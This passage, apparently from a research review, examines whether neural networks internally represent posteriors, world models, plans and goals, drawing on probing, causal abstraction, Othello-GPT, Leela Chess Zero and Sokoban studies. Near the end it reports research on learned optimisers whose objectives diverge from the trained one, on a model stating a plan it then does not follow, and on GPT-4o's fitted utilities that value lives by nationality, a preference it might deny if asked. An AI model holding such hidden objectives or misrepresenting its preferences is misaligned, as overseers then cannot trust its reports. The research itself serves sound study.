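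Ku and colleagues also report that the probabilities GPT-4 gave for an event and its opposite systematically failed to add up to 1, and that its errors resembled those people make. A model with such failures could still behave in a roughly Bayesian way on some tasks, but they make it risky to infer a general ability to handle probabilities from a good fit on one task.

### What a network's own continuations imply

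Most of these studies compare a network's next prediction with a Bayesian one. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, point out that different posteriors can lead to the same prediction. Before a coin is flipped, someone who thinks all biases are equally probable and someone who knows the coin came from the factory both give heads a probability of one half.

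Longer continuations can distinguish the two priors. We draw each flip using the network's predicted probability, feed the result back in as if it had happened, and continue for thousands of flips. A network that behaves as though the coin came from the factory will produce about 20% or 80% heads, so the results of many such runs will form two clusters. If the network treats all biases as equally probable, the results will be spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Starting from an empty input reveals the network's implicit prior, and starting after some real observations reveals its implicit posterior.

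Aswadi and colleagues applied this method to transformers trained on coins, urns, regression and sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. In a regression network trained on eight tasks, the implicit prior was concentrated near those tasks. The method also reproduced the shifts between memorising and generalising. In the urn task, with inputs of 16 draws, the method showed the effect of having more urns, but a direct comparison of predictions did not.

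When the regression network received examples of a task outside its training set, its implicit posterior matched neither predictor. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the network really departed from both or the method failed. The method assumes that the generated sequence settles into a pattern in which order no longer matters, and nobody has verified this for trained transformers.

They describe the recovered distributions as what a network "has actually internalized", but the method uses only the network's outputs. If we applied the method to the counter machine, the proportions of heads would spread evenly between 0% and 100%, exactly as under a uniform prior, although the machine stores only two counts. Other researchers have looked for posteriors in transformers' activations.

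### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts well has also learned the laws behind its data. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the simulated positions of planets in 10 million solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. The simulations used Newton's law of gravity, which makes the force on a planet proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

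The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small amount of new data, to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the correct values. A system that had organised its knowledge around masses, distances and velocities should generalise easily from these examples, but the network predicted the forces poorly.

After fine-tuning the network on more data from other systems, the researchers used a program to search for the equation that best described its answers. The program found a different equation for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled gravity. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

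A similar test used Othello, a board game in which the legal moves depend on the positions of all the pieces. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the networks often produced a wrong board on which the same moves were legal as on the real board. They had learned enough to predict the next move, which was all they were originally trained to do.

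These results do not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns capable agents that pursue goals, because the networks only predicted sequences. Failure on a new task also does not prove that a network lacks the relevant information. Wu's system B held the correct posterior but did not use it to classify, and fine-tuning might similarly fail to use information that a network already contains. The results do show that a network can predict orbits nearly perfectly and still do poorly on a closely related question.

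In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network received as input.

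Newton's laws require only two. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and the acceleration depends on the gravitational force. A network that sees 100 positions has another option, which is to work out the shape of the ellipse and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. Liu and colleagues used probes, simple models trained to read a quantity off a network's activations, to look for both kinds of information:

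| Positions the network can see | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing by accuracy would have favoured the network whose activations matched Newton's account less well. The probes detected this difference, which prediction accuracy did not reveal, but they show only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

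## Reading and altering the internal states of neural networks

In 1978, Anderson thought it unlikely that anyone would open a brain and see a representation directly. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have an advantage because they can record every activation while a network processes an input, change any of them, and run the rest of the computation again. However, they still have to work out what the activations represent.

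### What a probe can find

To train a probe, researchers run a network on many inputs, save its activations and label each set with the quantity they are looking for, such as the colour of the piece on a certain square. They then fit a small model to predict the label from the activations, and measure its accuracy on inputs not used in the fitting. The network's weights do not change. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results, while a non-linear probe is a small neural network. As with the probes for planetary orbits, high accuracy shows only that the information is present in the activations.

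The coin machine with two counters shows how much a probe can find in a very simple system. Suppose we want to read the grid machine's weights off the counters. After h heads in n flips, the logarithm of the weight on a bias θ is, apart from a constant that disappears in the rescaling,

h ln θ + (n − h) ln(1 − θ).

The counters hold h + 1 and n + 2, so for any θ between 0 and 1 the unnormalised log posterior is a weighted sum of the two readings plus a constant. A linear probe can compute it for every θ at once. Exponentiating and rescaling the results, as probes that output probabilities normally do, gives the whole posterior exactly. After seven heads in ten flips, for example, the probe's output correctly makes a bias of 0.7 about 2.3 times as probable as a bias of 0.5.

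One reading of this result is that the machine represents the posterior. The two counts are sufficient statistics, so anyone who has them can calculate the posterior without looking at the flips again. The machine uses the counts, and if we change them, its prediction changes to match the new posterior. On this view, the two counts encode the posterior, just as binary digits can encode a price.

The other reading is that the machine represents only the numbers of heads and flips, and the probe computes the posterior from them. We could train another probe to report the posterior for the factory's coins, which have a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8. The logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.8 is (2h − n) ln 4, which is also a weighted sum of the counts, so this probe would be perfect too. The same counters would then seem to represent two incompatible posteriors. A defender of the first reading can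 answer that only the posterior under a uniform prior matches what the machine prints. This is a good answer, but it relies on how the machine uses its counts, which the probe did not measure.

A flexible probe may also learn to compute the answer itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe learns to tell nouns from verbs using a language model's activations. In the control task, the researchers give each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Nothing in the language model's training would have taught it the labels, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising which label goes with which word. A probe is more informative if it does well on the real task and badly on the control task. Many researchers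 also try the same probe on an untrained network.

### Belief states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for posteriors in the activations of small transformers. (The residual stream is the set of activations that each layer adds to and passes on.) They trained the transformers on data from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move.

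One example is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know the process's hidden state, which is its position in the cycle. The observer's belief state is the probability they assign to each hidden state, given the symbols seen so far. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random symbol comes next. After 1 and then 0, the last symbol is equally likely to have been the random one or the fixed 0. In both cases, the next symbol has an even chance of being 0. But the chance that the symbol after that is 0 is 100% in the first case and 25% in the second. A network that discarded the difference between these belief states would predict worse one step later.

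In Shai and colleagues' main experiment, the process had three hidden states and three symbols. A belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, which we can plot as a point in a triangle. The belief states of an ideal observer form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 activations to the three probabilities, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. This also happened when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs and fitted the map again, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce the fractal from just any data. The fractal became sharper during training.

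Another process emitted two random binary symbols, then a third that was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between belief states in the transformer's activations matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, while the distances between next-symbol predictions gave an R² of only 0.31. The activations therefore contained more information than the network needed to predict the next symbol. No single layer held all of it, and the researchers found it only by combining the activations of every layer.

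This is much better evidence about internal states than a good fit to the outputs. However, Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the transformers carry out Bayesian updating. They also mention that someone had set a transformer's weights by hand to solve the task with three binary symbols perfectly, without any linear representation of the belief states. Evidently, even a transformer can predict optimally without the geometry they found.

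Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a transformer with one layer arrives at these belief states. Bayes' rule normally works through a sequence one symbol at a time, because each new belief depends on the previous one. Attention, the part of a transformer that collects information from earlier symbols, handles them all at once. They found that it computes approximately

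P(state) + the sum over the symbols so far of [P(state | that symbol) − P(state)].

Each symbol contributes a correction, calculated as if it were the only symbol in the sequence. Older symbols count for less, and in one network the influence shrank by a factor of 0.55 with each step back. The sums of these corrections form a different fractal from the ideal observer's, and the next part of the network converts it into a close match. The final activations look like the result of Bayesian updating, although the network did not update beliefs symbol by symbol.

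A high R² from such a probe needs to be compared with the result from an untrained network, as a smaller study shows. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained transformers on a process with four hidden states. When the symbols gave clear evidence of the state, a linear probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.925. But the probe's average divergence from those beliefs was 0.029 for the trained networks, 0.032 for untrained ones, and 0.027 when it received only the last four symbols and no network, so training had added almost nothing for the probe to find. Shai and colleagues' fractal did improve with training, so this objection does not apply directly to their result.

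### Transformers on tasks with known posteriors

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (December 2025), Agarwal, Dalal and Misra tested whether transformers carry out Bayesian inference or only rely on heuristics and memorised patterns. They used tasks for which they could calculate the correct posterior at every step.

In a pairing task, a hidden rule matches each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The network sees the pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. After 17 pairs, three outputs are left, so each should get a probability of one third. The entropy of this prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Each training sequence used a new rule from about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, too many for the network to memorise. In another task, each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states, and the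 network received the model's probabilities at the start.

The table gives the average difference, in bits, between the entropy of a network's predictions and the correct entropy. Mamba is a recent type of network that processes a sequence step by step, and the input determines what it keeps in memory. The plain network receives the whole sequence at once and has neither attention nor a memory.

| Network | Pairing task | Hidden Markov task |
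|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Plain network | 1.85 | 0.40 |

Another transformer of about the same size did far better on the hidden Markov task. Its error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the length it had trained on, and 0.029 bits, still small, on sequences two and a half times as long. This suggests that the network had learned a procedure it could apply at any point in a sequence, rather than a separate answer for each position.

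The results convincingly rule out memorisation but not heuristics, because a heuristic that always gives the right answer passes the same test. For the pairing task, one such heuristic is to cross off each output as it appears and divide the probability equally among the rest. This doesn't require considering any of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rules. Agarwal and colleagues describe their conclusion as "a statement about the input-output function" that the transformer computes. They also report that Mamba tracks the hidden states by a different mechanism from the transformer's, so their comparison includes two mechanisms with similar outputs.

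Their evidence about internals is weaker than their evidence about outputs. Removing any one layer of the transformer in the pairing task increased its error more than tenfold, but this would happen with any computation spread across the layers. The activations also lay along a curve, ordered by the posterior's entropy. In the pairing task, the entropy for a new input depends only on the number of pairs so far, so a network that only counted pairs could produce such a curve. Shai and colleagues' test was more demanding because they recovered the whole distribution, not just its entropy.

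### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Changing a network's activations can show whether the network uses the information a probe has found in them. If certain activations represent a white disc on a board, changing them to represent a black one should make the network act as if the disc were black. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the game of Othello, in which placing a disc is legal only if it encloses a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

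Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Its training data contained only lists of squares, such as E6 and F4, with no rules or description of the board. The move it ranked as most likely to come next was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It could not have relied on memorised games, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the training data excluded one of the four possible opening moves.

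The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% or so they achieved on an untrained network. Non-linear probes got the error down to 1.7%, compared with 26% on an untrained network. The large gap suggests that the probes were not simply working out the board for themselves. To test whether Othello-GPT used the information, the researchers edited it:

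1. Run the network on part of a game, read the board with the probe and pick a disc to change.
2. Adjust the activations in a middle layer, a little at a time, until the probe reports the altered board.
3. Do the same in every later layer, because information about the original board still reaches these layers by other routes.
4. Compare the moves that the network now predicts with the legal moves on the altered board.

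Editing reduced the errors in the network's predictions, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12 per case. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network was not trained on any game that led to such a board, so the edit cannot have worked by triggering a memorised one.

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that it was linear when they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Othello-GPT mainly tracks which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. Since the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe for colour cannot handle the switch.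 With the new labels, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. The researchers could also change a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers tested for the wrong quantity.

These edits are strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, in that it carries the information and uses it, but they do not show that it has a single procedure for updating the board and choosing moves. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the complete set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the model's internal board still changed the predictions correctly at this stage, with an average of 0.11 errors per case, so they suggested that several circuits work side by side. Studies of individual units also point to many local rules.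 For example, one unit becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and other units then correct it.

### Look-ahead in chess and planning in Sokoban

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated whether a network represents future moves as well as the current board. They studied the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible continuations. They removed the search program and used only the network, which proposes a move after processing the position once.

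In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should represent something about the rook on h4 when it chooses the knight move. Leela has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test this square by square. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They then changed each position slightly, in a way that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. Finally, they copied the activations for one square from the altered position into a run on the original, a technique called activation patching.

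In a middle layer, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's square and the one that differed between the positions, the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the best third move with 92% accuracy.

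Any one of these findings might have another explanation. For example, a square could matter because it is under attack rather than because a rook will move there. All three together are harder to explain without some form of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers positions up to seven moves ahead and more than one line of play, but that this depends heavily on the position.

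Look-ahead does not always determine the move Leela makes. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output was a different move. These puzzles also showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers shifted increasingly towards safe play. When the researchers changed the activations to counteract this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who saw only the wrong moves might have concluded that Leela had not looked ahead. Richens and colleagues accept that their own method has a similar weakness, since an agent may have a good world model but plan badly, and a probe may then recover knowledge that the agent's choices do not reveal.

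In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent had learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game or planning procedure. The researchers trained linear probes on its activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes through the level, which the agent extended and revised as it did more computation. When the researchers edited these routes in the activations, the agent tended to follow the new ones, even if they were longer.

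This result addresses a limitation of the experiment that accompanied the world-model theorem, which tested only agents designed to plan with an explicit model. As with Othello-GPT, the evidence is strong because the edits had specific effects that the researchers could predict.

### Causal abstraction

Interventions like these test whether a network works the same way as some simpler algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues gave a formal version of the test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher writes an algorithm with named variables, along with an alignment map that translates the network's internal states into values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and translating the result always gives the same values as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

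To test whether a variable in an algorithm aligns with part of a machine, researchers often copy that part's state from a run on one input into a run on another. For the machine with two counters, the algorithm might be "count the heads, count the flips and apply Laplace's rule". We run the machine on seven heads in ten flips, which leaves the counters at 8 and 12. We run it again on two heads in four flips, which leaves them at 3 and 6. We then copy the heads counter from the second run into the first, and the machine prints 3/12, or 0.25. If we make the same swap in the algorithm, it has two heads in ten flips and also gives 0.25. This supports aligning the variable "number of heads" with this counter.

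The outcome depends on how finely we divide the algorithm into variables. Suppose our algorithm instead keeps a posterior over biases and prints its mean. If the whole posterior is one variable, the counter machine passes this test too, because each pair of readings corresponds to exactly one posterior, and copying both counters has the same effect as copying the posterior. If each of the 1,001 weights is a separate variable, the machine fails, because no change to two counters can remove one weight and leave the others in proportion. The finer test therefore distinguishes the two machines, as the announcement about the factory did.

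Abdullah X applied a test of this kind to the process with four hidden states. He sorted each network's activations into four clusters, one for each state, and swapped activations between inputs. If the clusters are meaningful, a swap within a cluster should change the output less than a swap between clusters. The difference was 0.227 when the symbols gave clear evidence of the state, 0.072 when the evidence was moderate and 0.002 when it was poor. Every network predicted almost optimally, with an average loss within about 0.03 bits per symbol of the best possible, but describing a network as a machine with four states was reasonable only when the evidence was clear and nearly useless when it was poor.

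### Many explanations for the same network

Most researchers use linear alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any kind. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm if there is no limit on the map. They also found maps that passed the test perfectly for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

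The reason is similar to the objection to flexible probes. As long as a network's activations still distinguish between its inputs, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variables from them. When someone changes a variable, the map can produce whatever activations will make the network give the required output. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, much as the probe computed the posterior for the coin counters.

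One reply is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can do little computation of its own, so its success is stronger evidence about the network. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there are exceptions, such as the transformer with hand-chosen weights. Othello-GPT's representation of the board also seemed non-linear until Nanda and colleagues found the right way to describe the board. Linear maps are therefore better for supporting a hypothesis than for rejecting one. Researchers who need a more flexible map can test it on an untrained network, as with probes, and disregard any success it also has there.

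In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) also found that full access to the weights and activations of small networks was not enough to identify a single explanation of their behaviour under the usual standards. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several different circuits, each consisting of only some of a network's units and connections, reproduced the whole network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network, and the same algorithm could pass in different parts of it.

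Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may not matter if several algorithms fit the same network, as long as an explanation lets us predict and control it. That seems right for many practical purposes. If two accounts of the Sokoban agent both predict which route it will take after an edit, an engineer can use either. This is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a network contains a separate prior, because one algorithm might have a prior and another might not. The researcher then needs an intervention for which the two algorithms predict different results. Some disagreements between explanations may also be harmless, because a network can contain several circuits that do the same job, as Othello-GPT seems to.

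Richens and colleagues raise a different objection, that intervention tests risk circular reasoning. In these tests, researchers change what they take to be an agent's model of the world and check that it adapts its behaviour sensibly. But according to earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt, an agent that adapts sensibly to such changes must already have a causal model, so requiring this behaviour would assume the conclusion. Richens and colleagues add that when researchers train a probe on labels they chose themselves, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or partly in each.

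The charge of circularity fails for the Othello experiment because researchers measured whether the network responded sensibly, rather than assuming it would. The network could have kept predicting moves for the original board or started to predict nonsense, and the swaps between clusters show that such tests can give almost negative results. If sensible responses imply a causal model, then observing them is evidence of one. The worry about where the model is located is stronger. The best answer to it is the comparison with untrained networks, together with edits that use a simple map and work on boards far from the training data.

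These difficulties are smaller than those of working from behaviour alone. Anderson's theorist could choose the processes freely, but the processes in an artificial network can be inspected. Someone who says that the counter machine really works with 1,001 weights cannot point to any part that multiplies or stores them, and has to build the multiplication and storage into the alignment map.

The remaining choice is between descriptions of the same mechanism. Some of these descriptions predict different effects for an intervention that nobody has yet tried, so further experiments can distinguish them. Others predict the same effects for every intervention, so no measurement of the machine can distinguish them. For example, choosing between "the machine stores two counts" and "the machine stores a posterior in the form of two counts" requires deciding what the word "represent" should mean.

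## Studies of goals in AI agents that compare behaviour with internal states

The Sokoban experiment gave evidence that an agent forms plans and follows them. An agent can also reach a goal repeatedly without representing it, if training has given it habits that serve the goal. The two kinds of agent may behave identically in familiar conditions and differently in new ones. This gives researchers a practical reason to examine an agent's internal states if they want to predict what it will do outside its tests.

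### Searching for a goal and having useful habits

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Training similarly searches for weights that do well on a task, and the resulting network may or may not do any searching of its own. If it does, its objective may differ from the one training rewarded.

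Hubinger and colleagues call the goal that an ideal form of inverse reinforcement learning would infer from a system's actions its "behavioural objective". Every system has one, even a bottle cap, since its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. Having a behavioural objective is therefore not evidence that a system uses search.

Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door is red. In a new maze with a blue door and a red object, an agent that learned to seek doors will go to the door, and one that learned to seek red things will go to the object. This test distinguishes the two objectives, but it doesn't show whether the second agent plans a route to the object or just moves towards anything red out of habit. If we put the object behind a wall with a way round, a planner should take the detour, while the simple habit would lead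 the agent into the wall.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a number. They assume that a system pursues a certain goal with some degree of skill, and calculate how much better this assumption predicts its actions than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way. If it always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives each move a probability of 1 instead of 1/2, and the score is ln 1 − ln ½, or about 0.69. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

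0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ ≈ 0.19.

A mouse with one fixed reflex for each side would score 0.69, and so would a mouse that compared the two outcomes and preferred the one with cheese. The score also depends on which goals the researcher considers. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that knowing a network's algorithm could help identify the relevant goals, but they considered behavioural methods more practical at the time.

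Skill complicates such measures, because an agent may fail at a goal through lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's accuracy at measuring single blocks implies it could reach 17 cm, and it reaches 16.5 cm, then it has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choice, and its score is 0.75.

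All eight models, which date from 2025 or earlier, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. A low score shows that a model left some ability unused, but it doesn't show why. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short, which would compete with the goal in the prompt.

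### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with openly available weights. It received a complete map of a grid as text, with one symbol per square. Its task was to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. After reasoning briefly, it chose one move at a time.

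The researchers ran the agent ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and varied in how many walls they had. They counted a move as optimal if it lay on a shortest path. On average, 97% of moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Every move was optimal on grids without internal walls, but only 67% were in the densest mazes.

The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes preserve the length of the shortest path. None made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance, so the agent was probably not relying on a habit such as preferring to move right.

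In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. That 75% is based on few moves, since about 97% of all moves were optimal. In a third set, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up this key in 67% of runs.

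Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained keys and doors and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door. The behaviour alone is equally compatible with a second goal of collecting keys, a habit of approaching them or a misreading of the instructions.

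### What the probes found before and after reasoning

The researchers next trained probes on activations from a few tokens just before and just after the model's reasoning, using grids without keys. Each probe took the activations and a square's coordinates and classified the square as agent, goal, wall or empty. On 11×11 grids, a non-linear probe was right about 76% of the time and a linear one only 39%. The non-linear probe located the goal and the agent roughly, and often gave the same label to neighbouring squares. Even on the largest grids, its predicted position for each was on average less than two steps from the true one. It was worse at recovering walls.

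Other probes tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. The table shows how the results changed with reasoning.

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square, accuracy | 75% | 60% |
| Distance to the goal, average error | 3.2 steps | 2.7 steps |
| Next move, accuracy | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Using activations from before the reasoning, the best probe for longer plans predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But a probe that could detect only the next direction would also beat 0.1% by predicting that direction for all five moves, because paths often continue in a straight line.

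Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's activations from encoding a broad map towards encoding the next move. The results fit this account, but the probes covered only a few tokens, and the model could still use information stored at others. The probes also missed some of the information in the activations they covered. By the end of its reasoning, the model was usually almost certain to choose a particular move, yet the probe identified that move only two times in three.

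The probes let the researchers test whether the agent's mistakes made sense given its own picture of the grid, which behaviour alone could not show. They worked out the best moves on each decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since a random error will match the decoded map one time in three if the real grid and the decoded map each have one best move and those moves differ. The agent's moves were also optimal more often on the real grid (87%) than on the decoded map (82.5%), so the decoded map is at best an incomplete account of what guided them.

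Finding traces of the grid in GPT-OSS-20B's activations is also less surprising than finding the board in Othello-GPT's, because GPT-OSS-20B was given the whole grid as input. Arghal and colleagues do not report how well their probes perform on an untrained network.

The researchers also tried replacing the model's activations with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, using pairs of grids that required different moves. Replacing one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing all layers at once did change it, both for the tokens of the grid and for the token just before the answer. But replacing every layer's activations for the grid comes close to giving the model a different grid, and replacing them just before the answer may only insert a different answer, so neither result shows that the model uses the map that the probes found.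 A better test would move only the goal in the decoded map and check whether the agent heads for the new position, as the Sokoban agent followed its edited routes.

Such a test would still be about the location of a square labelled as the goal in the prompt. Other researchers have looked for preferences that nobody stated in the prompt.

### Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers generally repeated each question ten times, presented the outcomes in both orders, and fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

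P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and their variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Cycles made up under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random preferences. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny such a preference if asked directly.

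Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, and in larger models they did so almost as well as the fitted formula. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense" and referred to "genuine internal utilities".

The consistency is a real finding, because random or contradictory answers would not have produced it. But as with the representation theorems, a good fit does not require a stored utility. The probes add some internal evidence, though they may rely on descriptive features of an outcome, such as the sum of money involved, rather than an evaluation of it.

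One objection is that the answers may depend on the wording. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with different phrasings, labels and typing errors, and after long passages of unrelated software code. The utilities remained highly correlated. These checks answer the objection for changes that should not matter, but they all used a choice between two options. In another test, a model answered as various politicians, and the correlation between their rankings varied from 0.98 (Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez) to 0.13 (Sanders and Donald Trump). A change of role can therefore change the utilities greatly, and a fit does not show whether the utilities belong to the model or to a character it is playing.

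Another objection is that a forced choice makes a model express a preference even if it has none. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever option came first. The researchers interpret this as indifference, because GPT-4o consistently chose the money when it was raised to $10,000 and the car when the money was lowered to $1,000. Averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 preference, also improved the fit for many models. This defence is reasonable, but averaging would also hide a mere habit of choosing the first option when the decision is difficult.

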